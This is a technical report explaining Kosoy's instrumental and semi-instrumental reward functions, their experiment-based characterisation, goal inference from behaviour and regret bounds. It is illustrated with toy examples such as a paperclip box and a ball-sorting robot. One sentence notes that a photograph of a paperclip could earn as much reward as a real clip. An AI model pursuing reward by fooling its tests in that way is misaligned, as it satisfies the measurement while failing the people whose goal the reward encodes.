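Every affine function on the square is continuous, and the same is true for any finite number of steps. Continuity matters only when the future is infinite, where it limits how strongly a reward can depend on distant events. Two states in $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$ are close if their probabilities nearly agree over a long initial stretch, and a continuous reward must give nearby states similar values. For any tolerance, there is a single number $n$ such that any two states that agree for the first $n$ steps have rewards within that tolerance of each other. This uniformity follows from the compactness of $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$, which means here that every infinite sequence of states has a subsequence that converges to a state in the set.

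Suppose an agent can watch a light but not influence it, and $R$ is the probability that the light ever turns red (own example). $R$ is affine because the probability of an event in a mixture of environments is the weighted average of its probabilities in each. Let $\mu_n$ be the environment in which the light first turns red in round $n$, and $\mu_\infty$ the one in which it never does. The first $n-1$ rounds of $\mu_n$ and $\mu_\infty$ are identical, so $\mu_n$ converges to $\mu_\infty$ as $n$ grows. But $R$ is 1 for every $\mu_n$ and 0 for $\mu_\infty$, so it is discontinuous at $\mu_\infty$.

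No fixed amount of practice guarantees that an agent can learn to achieve a goal of this kind. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give an agent two actions and the goal of eventually reaching a certain state. On each attempt, the right action reaches that state with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the wrong action leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which, but it may practise, with restarts, before it settles on a policy. In $N$ attempts, the probability that it sees anything informative is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 1,000 attempts and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, that is about 0.1%. For any amount of practice, there is an $\varepsilon$ so small that the agent will almost certainly learn nothing, even though always choosing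 the right action is certain to succeed in the end.

Yang and colleagues prove that this problem arises generally for goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An agent can learn to pursue such a goal, with a guarantee on the result, only if it is always settled within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has met the goal. One way around this is to make assumptions about the environment. For example, if the agent knew that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.001, about 3,000 attempts would give it a 95% chance of seeing something informative.

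*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that continuity is enough for learning from a finite number of samples. The goals it considers score a whole infinite sequence of states and actions. If the score is continuous, it can hardly change after some horizon, so the agent can replace the goal with one that ends at that horizon and use a standard learning method. These scores apply to one course of events, whereas Kosoy's rewards apply to everything the world might do. In both settings, continuity allows a finite stretch of experience to approximate an infinite one.

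A designer who cares about the red light can keep most of what matters by giving less weight to later rounds. If the light first turns red in round $T$, let the reward be $2^{-T}$, or 0 if it never does, and take the average when $T$ is uncertain. This reward is continuous. For example, after ten rounds without a red light, later rounds can contribute at most $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. However, the agent now prefers an early red light to a late one.

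### Rewards as experiments

Kosoy's second definition starts from experiments. A terminable policy can choose to stop instead of taking another action, and it must stop with probability 1 in every environment. "Watch until the light turns red" doesn't qualify, because it never stops in $\mu_\infty$. "Toss a fair coin after each round and stop at the first heads" does qualify, although no fixed number of rounds is sure to be enough. When the policy $\pi$ stops, a bounded scoring rule $r$ assigns a number to the history $h$ that it has produced. The reward of environment $\mu$ is the expected score,

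$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}\left[r(h)\right].$$

Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions are equivalent:

- For every terminable policy and every bounded scoring rule, the expected score is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state.
- For every continuous affine function with values between 0 and 1, there is a terminable policy and a scoring rule, with scores between −2 and 2, whose expected score equals that function.

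The second part provides an unbiased estimate of every instrumental reward. The estimate is for the state at the start of the experiment, so an experiment may destroy what it measures. When Clippy opens the shutter and sees a clip, it learns that the box was in a good state, even though the manipulators are already wrecking it.

In the two-test box, take the last reward in the table, $R=0.2+0.5p+0.3q$. The agent can't run both tests, but it can toss a fair coin to decide which one to run. It then uses the following scores:

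| Test | Positive result | Negative result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and look for a clip | 1.2 | 0.2 | $0.2+p$ |
| Shake and listen for a rattle | 0.8 | 0.2 | $0.2+0.6q$ |

Each test happens half the time, so the overall expected score is

$$\tfrac12(0.2+p)+\tfrac12(0.2+0.6q)=0.2+0.5p+0.3q .$$

Each test is used in only half of the runs, so the score for a positive result must be double its contribution to the reward. A clip adds 0.5 to the reward, so seeing one adds 1 to the score. The procedure is still an experiment when the agent chooses the test at random. *Physical Equivalence of Pure States and Derivation of Qubit* (2010) adopts the same principle for physical measurements. If an observer can perform either of two measurements, then performing one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$ is also a measurement.

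No scoring rule could do the same for $pq$. Each box yields only one test result, so the expected score is always a constant plus multiples of $p$ and $q$.

The experiment isn't unique. Kosoy's proof constructs another, which chooses each test with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with its result. Here those amounts are 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent would open the shutter with probability 5/8 and shake the box with probability 3/8. Either test then scores 1 for a positive result and 0.2 for a negative one. The expected score is the same function as before, and no score exceeds 1.

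A single run gives a crude estimate of the reward under either scheme. If $p=0.6$ and $q=0.5$, the true reward is 0.65. The coin-toss version gives 1.2, 0.8 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.43, which Kosoy's recipe reduces to 0.40. For the average to have a standard error of 0.05, the agent would have to test 75 boxes in the same state with the coin toss, or 63 with the recipe. Theorem 1 guarantees that the errors average out and that the experiment ends, but it does not bound the experiment's expected duration, which matters for learning.

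### Why the theorem holds

The first direction starts with an arbitrary experiment. Its expected score is affine because a mixture of environments produces the matching mixture of histories, and an expectation over a mixture is an average of expectations. As for continuity, if two environments nearly agree for $n$ rounds, their expected scores can differ noticeably only because of runs that last longer than $n$ rounds.

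Such runs must be rare in all environments at once. This isn't obvious, because an experiment that ends in every environment could still take longer and longer across a series of environments. Kosoy uses compactness to rule this out. Suppose that for arbitrarily large $n$ there were environments in which the experiment had more than a 1% chance of lasting longer than $n$ rounds. Some sequence of these environments would converge to a limit in which the experiment had at least a 1% chance of never ending. This is impossible because a terminable policy ends with probability 1 in every environment.

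The other direction has to construct an experiment from a function, and Kosoy does so in three stages.

The first stage handles rewards that depend on finitely many steps. The agent picks its first action with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with the world's response to that action, as in the 5/8 and 3/8 above. After seeing the response, it repeats this from the next state until no steps remain. This works because an affine reward, which has no terms like $pq$, is a sum of separate contributions from each action, so the agent can sample one contribution and scale up the score.

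The second stage approximates the full reward $R$ by rewards $\tilde R_n$ that depend on only $n$ steps. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the largest difference in $R$ between two states that agree for $n$ steps. Kosoy shows that some affine $\tilde R_n$ is always within $\tfrac32\epsilon_n$ of $R$. By continuity, $\epsilon_n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the approximations become arbitrarily accurate.

In the third stage, Kosoy writes $R$ as a first approximation plus an infinite series of corrections. Let $\delta_k$ be the maximum size of correction $k$. Skipping ahead quickly enough in the list of approximations keeps the sum of all the $\delta_k$ below 1. The agent selects one term at random, giving the first approximation a probability of $1/C$ and correction $k$ a probability of $\delta_k/C$, where $C=1+\sum_k\delta_k$. It then runs only the experiment for that term, which always ends because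 each term depends on finitely many steps. To compensate for the terms it skips, the agent multiplies the score by $C$, which is less than 2, hence the range from −2 to 2. Kosoy remarks that this range isn't the best possible, and that only the existence of some fixed bound matters later.

In the red light example, the reward is $2^{-T}$, where $T$ is the round in which the light first turns red. To estimate it, the agent watches the light, tosses a fair coin after each round and stops at the first heads. It scores 1 if the light first turned red in the last round it watched, and 0 otherwise. The experiment lasts exactly $n$ rounds with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected score is $2^{-T}$. On average the agent watches for two rounds, although the reward depends on the entire future.

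### One function for every ontology

An instrumental reward function mentions only actions and observations, and any model of the world that can predict observations automatically gives each of its states a value. Suppose that a model has hidden states and a transition rule $T$. Kosoy defines a map $I_T$ that takes each hidden state $s$ to the instrumental state it produces. For action $a$ and observation $o$, the map adds up the probabilities of all the ways to see $o$, and does the same for the states that follow:

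$$I_T(s)_{ao}=\Big(\sum_{s'}T(s',o\mid s,a)\,I_T(s'),\ \sum_{s'}T(s',o\mid s,a)\Big).$$

The first entry is the weighted description of what comes next, and the second is the probability of $o$. The value of $s$ in this model is $R(I_T(s))$. If the agent replaces its model, it recalculates $I_T$ and keeps $R$.

Suppose the agent first believes that a box can contain only a loose clip, a wedged clip, a loose screw or nothing (own example). With $R=0.2+0.5p+0.3q$, these are worth 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The agent then adopts a better theory, in which there are no permanent clips or screws, only bits of wire whose shape and grip change all the time. Under this theory, a certain wire would look like a clip half the time if the agent opened the shutter, and would rattle half the time if the agent shook the box. Its value is $0.2+0.25+0.15=0.6$, which can be calculated without deciding whether the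 wire is really a clip.

The affine condition keeps this consistent with the old ontology. One translator might describe the wire as "half a loose clip, half nothing", which gives $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.6$. Another might describe it as "half a wedged clip, half a loose screw", which gives $\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.6$. If the agent were instead rewarded only for boxes that have both a clip and a rattle, the first translation would give 1/2 and the second 0, and the agent would face an ontological crisis of the kind de Blanc described. The corner equation ensures that such translations always give the same reward, so the agent doesn't need to choose between them.

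In a 2023 survey, Kosoy adds that an arbitrary ontology usually limits what an agent can expect to see, and asks why the real world should respect a limit that comes from somebody's values. An agent that has to explain nuclear physics by imagining a giant computer made of basic atoms is limited in this way. Instrumental states can also serve as an ontology, but they impose no such limit, because every possible pattern of responses is a point in $\mathrm{IS}_\omega$.

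The independence from ontology has limits. Kosoy fixes the sets of actions and observations at the start, so "any ontology" means any model of the same interface. If Clippy gets a new camera, its old reward function doesn't apply to the new observations until someone extends it. Instrumental reward functions also don't help to compare the goals of two agents with different senses. Finally, the reward depends on the test results, regardless of what produces them, so a photograph of a paperclip behind the glass could earn as much reward as a paperclip.

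## Rewarding what has already happened: semi-instrumental reward functions

A lamp either flashes red once or doesn't, and after that it stays dark whatever the agent does (own example). The flash leaves no mark on anything the agent could examine. Every later course of action therefore has the same observable results whether or not the lamp flashed, so the two possible worlds are in the same instrumental state. Every instrumental reward function must give them the same value, so none can represent the goal "the lamp has flashed", even if the agent saw the flash.

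The agent's history still contains the flash, however. Kosoy therefore also defines a wider class of rewards, which depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. A semi-instrumental reward function is a function

$$R:(A\times O)^*\times \mathrm{IS}_\omega\to\mathbb{R},$$

where $(A\times O)^*$ is the set of all finite histories. For each history $h$, $R(h,\mu)$ must be continuous and affine in the instrumental state $\mu$, but it can vary with $h$ in any way at all. For the lamp, a designer can set $R(h,\mu)=1$ if $h$ contains a red flash and 0 otherwise.

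The affine condition doesn't apply to the history because it was meant for mixtures that the agent can't tell apart. An agent knows its own history, so there is no mixture to average over. A reward for "exactly one of a clip and a rattle" failed the condition when the agent could run only one of the two tests. But if the agent has watched two lamps, a reward for exactly one of them having flashed is acceptable.

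### One experiment for each history

Once the history is fixed, what remains is an ordinary instrumental reward, so Theorem 1 applies to each history separately. For every $h$ there is a terminable policy $\pi_h$ and a bounded scoring rule $r_h$ such that

$$R(h,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h'\sim\mu\pi_h}\left[r_h(h')\right],$$

where $h'$ is the record of the experiment. The agent looks at what has happened so far, picks the experiment that goes with it, and scores the result by the matching rule.

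Suppose the lamp shows what a customer wants from the box with two tests (own example). A red flash means the customer wants a box that contains a clip, and no flash means they want one that rattles. The reward is $p$ after a flash and $q$ otherwise. To estimate it, the agent opens the shutter if it saw a flash and shakes the box if it didn't, scoring 1 for a positive result. This reward isn't perceptible, since the lamp reveals nothing about the box's contents. It isn't instrumental either, because the same box can give a reward of $p$ or $q$, depending on the lamp.

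Suppose $p=0.9$ and $q=0.2$, and the agent forgets whether the lamp flashed. It could learn both numbers by testing many boxes in the same state, but it would still not know which of them was its reward. Kosoy gives this as the drawback of the wider class, because an agent that forgets its history "might never be able to estimate the reward again". With an instrumental reward, the agent could lose all its memory and still estimate the reward by repeating the same experiment.

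The amount of memory the agent needs depends on the reward. Here it needs one bit. In Baisero and Amato's corridor, where the reward depends on whether the agent is carrying a load, it needs to remember which end it visited last. In the worst case, it needs to remember its entire history, because each history could have its own experiment and scoring rule. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^n$ histories of length $n$, which is more than a million after ten rounds.

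Perceptible and instrumental rewards are both special cases of semi-instrumental rewards. A perceptible reward has the form $R(h,\mu)=f(h)$, so its experiment stops immediately and the score is $f(h)$. An instrumental reward has the form $R(h,\mu)=R(\mu)$, so it uses the same experiment and scoring rule for every history. Only constant functions belong to both classes.

| What the agent values | Experiment after history $h$ | Class |
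|---|---|---|
| The lamp has flashed | Stop at once; score 1 if $h$ contains a flash | Perceptible |
| The box would show a clip | Open the shutter, whatever $h$ is | Instrumental |
| The box suits the customer | Open the shutter if $h$ contains a flash, otherwise shake the box | Semi-instrumental only |
| Everything equally, at 1/2 | Stop at once; score 1/2 | Both perceptible and instrumental |

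Kosoy's 2019 regret theorem covers semi-instrumental rewards that depend on the past only through the latest observation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that the learnability results very likely extend to the rest of the class, but does not prove it.

### A reward that fits any policy

Kosoy sees some interest in studying the narrower class on its own, because any policy is optimal for some reward function that depends on the whole history. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, let the reward be 1 before the first action. After that, let it be 1 if the last action in the history is the one $\pi$ would have chosen at that point, and 0 otherwise. In every environment, an agent that follows $\pi$ earns 1 in every round, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any agent could earn. So $\pi$ is optimal under any prior. If $\pi$ sometimes chooses at random, the designer can reward every action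 that $\pi$ might have taken. Then $\pi$ is still optimal, though other policies may be optimal too.

A policy can be optimal for a semi-instrumental reward function without being any good. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. Kosoy concludes that without further assumptions, semi-instrumental rewards can't be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. The policy-matching reward doesn't involve the instrumental state, so ordinary perceptible rewards have the same problem if they can depend on the whole history.

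Kosoy suggests that instrumental rewards are arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment. Kosoy writes that being optimal for one of them "seems like a stronger condition", but doesn't prove it. Whether it is true depends on how one states the condition.

An agent has a keypad with two buttons that do nothing (own example). In every round, a screen shows a new fair coin toss, whichever button the agent presses. The agent's actions have no effect on the instrumental state, so all policies have the same expected total under any instrumental reward. An instrumental reward therefore cannot favour always pressing the left button over always pressing the right, but the policy-matching reward can.

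But if all policies tie, all of them are optimal. A constant function is also instrumental by definition, and every policy is optimal for it in every environment. So "optimal for some instrumental reward function", taken literally, is true of every policy and is not a stronger condition. Excluding constant functions isn't enough, because even a reward that varies produces a tie on this keypad. A better requirement is that some other policy earns strictly less under the agent's prior. No policy on the dead keypad meets it, which seems right.

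Even with this requirement, the restriction rules out little when the world contains records of the past. For example, suppose there is a third button, "look", which displays which of the other two buttons the agent pressed last and leaves the record unchanged. The probability that pressing "look" would show "left" is a nontrivial instrumental reward, and it makes "always press left" optimal.

Uncertainty about the record need not prevent this. Suppose the agent thinks the display may have the two names swapped. Always pressing left would then earn nothing on a swapped keypad, so a good agent would check the display and adapt. But consider a slightly longer experiment, in which the agent looks at the display, presses left, looks again, and scores 1 if the two displays agree. They agree exactly when the last button pressed before the experiment was the left one, whether or not the names are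 swapped. With this score as the reward, always pressing left is optimal on both keypads.

So the narrower class is better in one respect. The policy-matching reward makes its policy strictly better than some other policy in every environment, while no instrumental reward can do this where actions leave no trace. Where they do leave a trace, an instrumental reward may be just as contrived. A contrived prior can also make a policy optimal without a contrived reward. For example, an agent certain that any departure from $\pi$ would destroy all paperclips forever will find $\pi$ optimal for making paperclips.

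### Inferring goals from behaviour

The same problem arises when an observer tries to work out what somebody wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ is what the person values, and the planner $p$, which contains all of the person's biases, turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

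They assume that the observer knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation can't help. Even so, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because for every $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. If someone drinks coffee every morning, for example, there are at least three explanations (own example):

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces coffee drinking regardless.
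- The person values each action that they in fact take, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person disvalues each of those actions, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first explanation uses a constant reward. The second uses the policy-matching reward, with the current state in place of the history.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains $\pi$ also provides a way to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. A program that computes $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to build any of the three pairs above, so in a reasonable programming language, each of them is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.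 Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanations people would accept are considerably longer. Irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable account of a person would have to quantify many such biases. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. The two conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. Without these assumptions, a helper could do badly. They apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy a helper follows without knowing the reward function, its regret is at least half of the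 worst possible for some reward function.

### Charging for complicated goals

Kosoy disagrees with this conclusion. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that a policy-matching utility function (a score for the agent's whole course of experience) makes any policy optimal for any prior, but proposes to penalise utility functions for their complexity. If the prior is known, the proposed measure of how agentic a policy $\pi$ is can be written as

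$$g(\pi)=\max_U\Big[\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big].$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as $\pi$ on $U$. The second is the length of the shortest description of $U$. A utility function is a plausible goal for the agent if it comes close to the maximum, which requires it to be much simpler than any policy that does as well as $\pi$ on it.

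Suppose the shortest program for $\pi$ has 5,000 bits, and $\pi$ is very good at achieving a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe (own example, with round numbers):

| Candidate utility function | Shortest program that does as well | Length of the description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match $\pi$ | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| A constant | A few | A few | About 0 |
| The goal that $\pi$ achieves | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
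| The opposite of that goal | A few | 1,000 | About −1,000 |

This excludes the contrived, constant and reversed rewards. The constant reward is ruled out because a trivial program does as well on it as $\pi$ does, so the penalty also supplies the condition that was missing for instrumental rewards. Kosoy's full measure also penalizes a complicated prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already tried using simplicity as a criterion, but they looked for the shortest explanation overall. The policy-matching reward does well by that standard because it is hardly longer than the policy, and Kosoy's measure gives it a score of zero for the same reason. But Kosoy's measure gives higher scores to goals that the agent is good at achieving, which is an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann could fairly call this a normative assumption, though a much more general one than a catalogue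 of human biases. The remaining disagreement is about whether a theory of agency can justify the assumption without appealing to human judgement.

In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader objected that the measure gives low scores to some very strong optimisers because they are short programs. For example, a program that examines every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly, but it would be barely longer than the rules of chess and the goal of winning, so its score for this goal would be close to zero. Kosoy agreed that the version with unlimited computation is only a toy model, and that a realistic one should also count the computation a policy uses.

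The measure may also fail to identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function, but withdrew the conjecture in its original form after another reader questioned it. If an agent never takes a certain action, one can set its utility to zero in every future after that action, and the same behaviour remains optimal. The goals of imperfect agents are even harder to infer, and Kosoy expects more or less exact inference only in the limit of perfect agency, where there is no room for improvement. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever a more capable helper could gain.

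*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) counts a decision as directed at a utility function to the extent that the decision can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. The policy-matching function would predict a deterministic policy perfectly, so this approach also needs to restrict the utility functions it considers.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Some ordinary tasks need a reward that depends on the past. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) consider a robot on a grid that must go all the way around a central obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. The reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. No such reward makes the two circuits strictly better than every other deterministic policy that chooses moves by position, because a clockwise move is correct only if the robot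 was already going clockwise.

A smaller task of theirs has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. To see why this is impossible to express, suppose the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Let $V_{ij}$ be the total for a policy that takes action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second. This total is one contribution from the first state plus another from the second, so

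$$V_{11}+V_{22}=V_{12}+V_{21}.$$

This is the corner equation from the two-test box. The task requires both $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ to be greater than $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$, which would make the right-hand side larger than the left.

An instrumental reward can't express either task. The robot's position determines how the world will respond to it, so an instrumental reward is a function of position. In the two-state example, the actions don't affect what happens later, so all policies score the same. A semi-instrumental reward can express both tasks with only a short memory. It can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot continues in the same direction around the obstacle, and whenever the other agent's last two actions differ.

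Such tasks are not rare. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, state-based rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Later work describes the limits more exactly. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions under which maximising a sum of rewards can represent a goal, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) derives conditions for three classes of task.

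Abel and colleagues nevertheless set history-based rewards aside, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that it isn't clear an agent could learn from them. A designer can often avoid this problem by adding only the relevant part of the past to the state. If the robot's state includes its last direction of travel as well as its position, a state-based reward can express the task. The more of the past a designer adds, the more tasks a reward can express, and once the state contains the whole history, every deterministic policy has its own policy-matching reward.

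## Sorting balls of unknown weight: learning a reward that must be tested

Clippy's reward is imperceptible because Clippy can't see into the box. But a reward can also be imperceptible when the agent sees the whole state of its world. Kosoy's example is a robot that must sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot sees the colour, size and position of every ball, the bins, and its own arms. It doesn't know which metal is heavier, and sorting alone won't teach it. To find out, it has to experiment with a ball, for example by putting it on a scale.

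In an ordinary MDP, the designer states the reward of every state, and the agent only has to learn how its actions change the state. Here the robot needs to know how the world works before it can tell what a state is worth. Kosoy describes the visible state as a label whose physical meaning is unknown. Formally, the observation is the state itself, so $O=S$, and the designer supplies a function $R(s,\mu)$ of the visible state $s$ and the instrumental state $\mu$, which is continuous and affine in $\mu$. A hypothesis about the transition rule $T$ determines the instrumental state $I_T(s)$ behind each label, and with it a reward for each label:

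$$R_T(s)=R(s,I_T(s)).$$

The robot has two hypotheses, which agree about how balls move but disagree about what the scale will show. A state with all the gold in the bin for heavy balls has a high reward under one hypothesis and a low reward under the other. This reward function is semi-instrumental, but it depends on the history only through the current state.

### How much weighing is worthwhile

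Suppose the robot works for 1,000 steps and earns 1 point for each step in which it sorts correctly, but never sees its points (own example). A weighing takes 4 steps, during which the robot earns nothing. Each weighing correctly identifies the heavier metal 80% of the time, independently of the others. At the start, the robot thinks either metal is equally likely to be heavier.

If it guesses, it earns 1,000 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 500. If it first makes $n$ weighings and goes with the majority, it has $1000-4n$ steps left for sorting:

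| Weighings | Steps left | Chance of choosing the right metal | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 996 | 80% | 797 |
| 3 | 988 | 89.6% | 885 |
| 5 | 980 | 94.2% | 923 |
| 9 | 964 | 98.0% | 945 |
| 11 | 956 | 98.8% | 945 |
| 13 | 948 | 99.3% | 941 |

Nine weighings are slightly better than eleven (945.1 points against 944.9). A robot that knew the answer from the start would earn 1,000, so the regret is about 55 points, or 0.055 per step.

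The robot can do better still by using the results to decide when to stop. Each weighing that favours gold multiplies the odds for gold by 4, and each one that favours silver divides them by 4. If the robot keeps weighing until one metal is four results ahead, the odds for that metal are 256 to 1. This takes 6.6 weighings on average and earns about 970 points.

In Kosoy's terms, the reward must be a function of how the world would respond to the robot. One suitable reward is the probability that a weighing would confirm the current sorting, which is 0.8 when the sorting is correct and 0.2 when it isn't. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 converts this reward into the points above. The experiment for this reward is a single weighing, scored 1 if the result agrees with the sorting and 0 otherwise.

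### Experiments with a bounded expected length

The sum above works because a weighing always takes 4 steps. In general, Theorem 1 guarantees only that an experiment ends, and its expected length may be infinite.

This can happen with the light that may turn red one day. Let the reward be $1/n$ if the light first turns red in round $n$, and 0 if it never does (own example). This reward is continuous, and averaging over uncertain $n$ makes it affine. Until round $n$, the environment where the light turns red in that round looks the same as the one where it never does. An experiment can give them different expected scores only if it sometimes lasts at least $n$ rounds. To produce a difference of $1/n$ with bounded scores, it must last that long with probability at least $c/n$, for some fixed $c>0$. The expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all $n$, and $\sum_n c/n$ is infinite.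 So every experiment for this reward has infinite expected length if the light never turns red.

Kosoy's Proposition 5 identifies a class of rewards that avoid this problem. Choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and define the distance between two environments as

$$d^{\lambda}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{n}\lambda^{n}\,d_{\mathrm{tv}}(\mu_n,\nu_n),$$

where $\mu_n$ is the $n$-step version of $\mu$, and $d_{\mathrm{tv}}$ is the largest difference that any affine function with values between 0 and 1 can have between the two. A difference that first appears in a late round thus counts for very little. If there is a constant $K$ such that

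$$|R(\mu)-R(\nu)|\le K\,d^{\lambda}(\mu,\nu)$$

for all environments, then some experiment for $R$ has an expected length below a fixed limit, whatever the environment.

The proof reuses the series of corrections from Theorem 1. When two environments agree for $n$ steps, their rewards differ by at most $K\lambda^{n+1}$, so the corrections shrink geometrically. The agent rarely selects a correction that needs a long experiment, and the expected length is at most

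$$\frac{3K}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

With $K=1$, this is 4.5 steps for $\lambda=0.5$, about 257 for $\lambda=0.9$ and about 29,600 for $\lambda=0.99$. The range of the scores may also grow, to about ±27 for $\lambda=0.9$, which makes each run noisier.

The reward $2^{-n}$ for a light that first turns red in round $n$ meets the condition, for example with $\lambda=0.6$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a reward of $1/n^2$ fails it for every $\lambda$ but still has a short experiment (this report's own example). The agent decides at random how many rounds to watch, so that the chance of watching at least $n$ rounds is $1/n^2$, and scores 1 if it sees red. On average it watches for at most about 1.64 rounds. Kosoy did not know an elegant way to characterise all the rewards that have such experiments.

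### The regret bound

Theorem 2 shows that an agent can learn to pursue a reward like the robot's. The designer fixes finite sets of states $S$ and actions $A$, a closed set $\mathcal H$ of possible transition rules, a prior $\zeta$ over $\mathcal H$, and a reward function $R(s,\mu)$ with values between 0 and 1. For each visible state $s$, the agent also has a terminable policy and a scoring rule, with scores between 0 and 1, whose expected score is $R(s,\mu)$ in every environment $\mu$. Then there is a policy for each discount factor $\gamma$ such that

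$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\le C .$$

In other words, once the agent plans far enough ahead, its regret is at most roughly $C$ times the cube root. The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)$ is the Bayesian regret per unit of time, averaged over transition rules drawn from $\zeta$.
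- $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the estimation time, the longest expected length of the reward experiment over all visible states and environments.
- $\tau$ is the bias span, the most total reward that an agent could lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best one, if it knew the transition rule and acted optimally. With $V_T(s,\gamma)$ as the best possible value per unit of time from state $s$, it is $\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\max_{T\in\mathcal H}\,(\max_s V_T(s,\gamma)-\min_s V_T(s,\gamma))/(1-\gamma)$.
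- $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ measure the complexity of the set of candidate reward functions, $\{R_T : T\in\mathcal H\}$.
- $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on any feature of the problem. Kosoy doesn't calculate its value.

Kosoy introduced the two dimensions in an earlier essay, *Dimensional regret without resets*. $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$ is the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension. The number of functions needed to approximate every candidate to within an error $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-D_{\mathrm{MB}}}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$, named after Russo, Van Roy and Osband, describes how much tests in some states reveal about the reward in others. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, for each state, two candidates can nearly agree on all the earlier states and still differ noticeably on that one.

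The robot has only two candidate reward functions. A finite set has $D_{\mathrm{MB}}=0$, and a set of $k$ functions has $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ of at most $k(k-1)/2$, which is 1 here. The dimension terms therefore multiply to $(0+1)(1+1)=2$. If there were instead ten visible states with unrelated rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, both dimensions would be 10 and the product would be 121 (own example). The product enters the bound under a cube root, so the bound would be about four times as large.

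### Sample, act, test

The algorithm behind Theorem 2 modifies posterior sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts as if a randomly chosen hypothesis were true. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities that the agent currently assigns to the hypotheses.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps, between 1 and $2\ell-1$, so that the average is $\ell$.
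3. Run the reward experiment for the state that the agent has reached, and update the probabilities.

Sampling keeps the agent trying every hypothesis that remains plausible and simplifies the analysis. Given what the agent has seen, the sampled hypothesis and the true one have the same probability distribution, so the best value under each is equal on average. The regret during an episode therefore comes from the gap between what the sampled hypothesis predicts for its own best policy and what that policy actually achieves. Errors about transitions and errors about rewards both contribute to this gap. The agent gets evidence about transitions at every step, but the proof relies on the experiments' scores for evidence about rewards.

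The random length prevents a mismatch between the states the agent visits and those it tests. Suppose the robot alternates between two workstations (own example). If every episode lasted exactly 20 steps and each experiment returned it to the same place, it would always test at the same workstation. With a random length, the robot has at least a $1/(2\ell)$ chance of stopping to test at any step it reaches.

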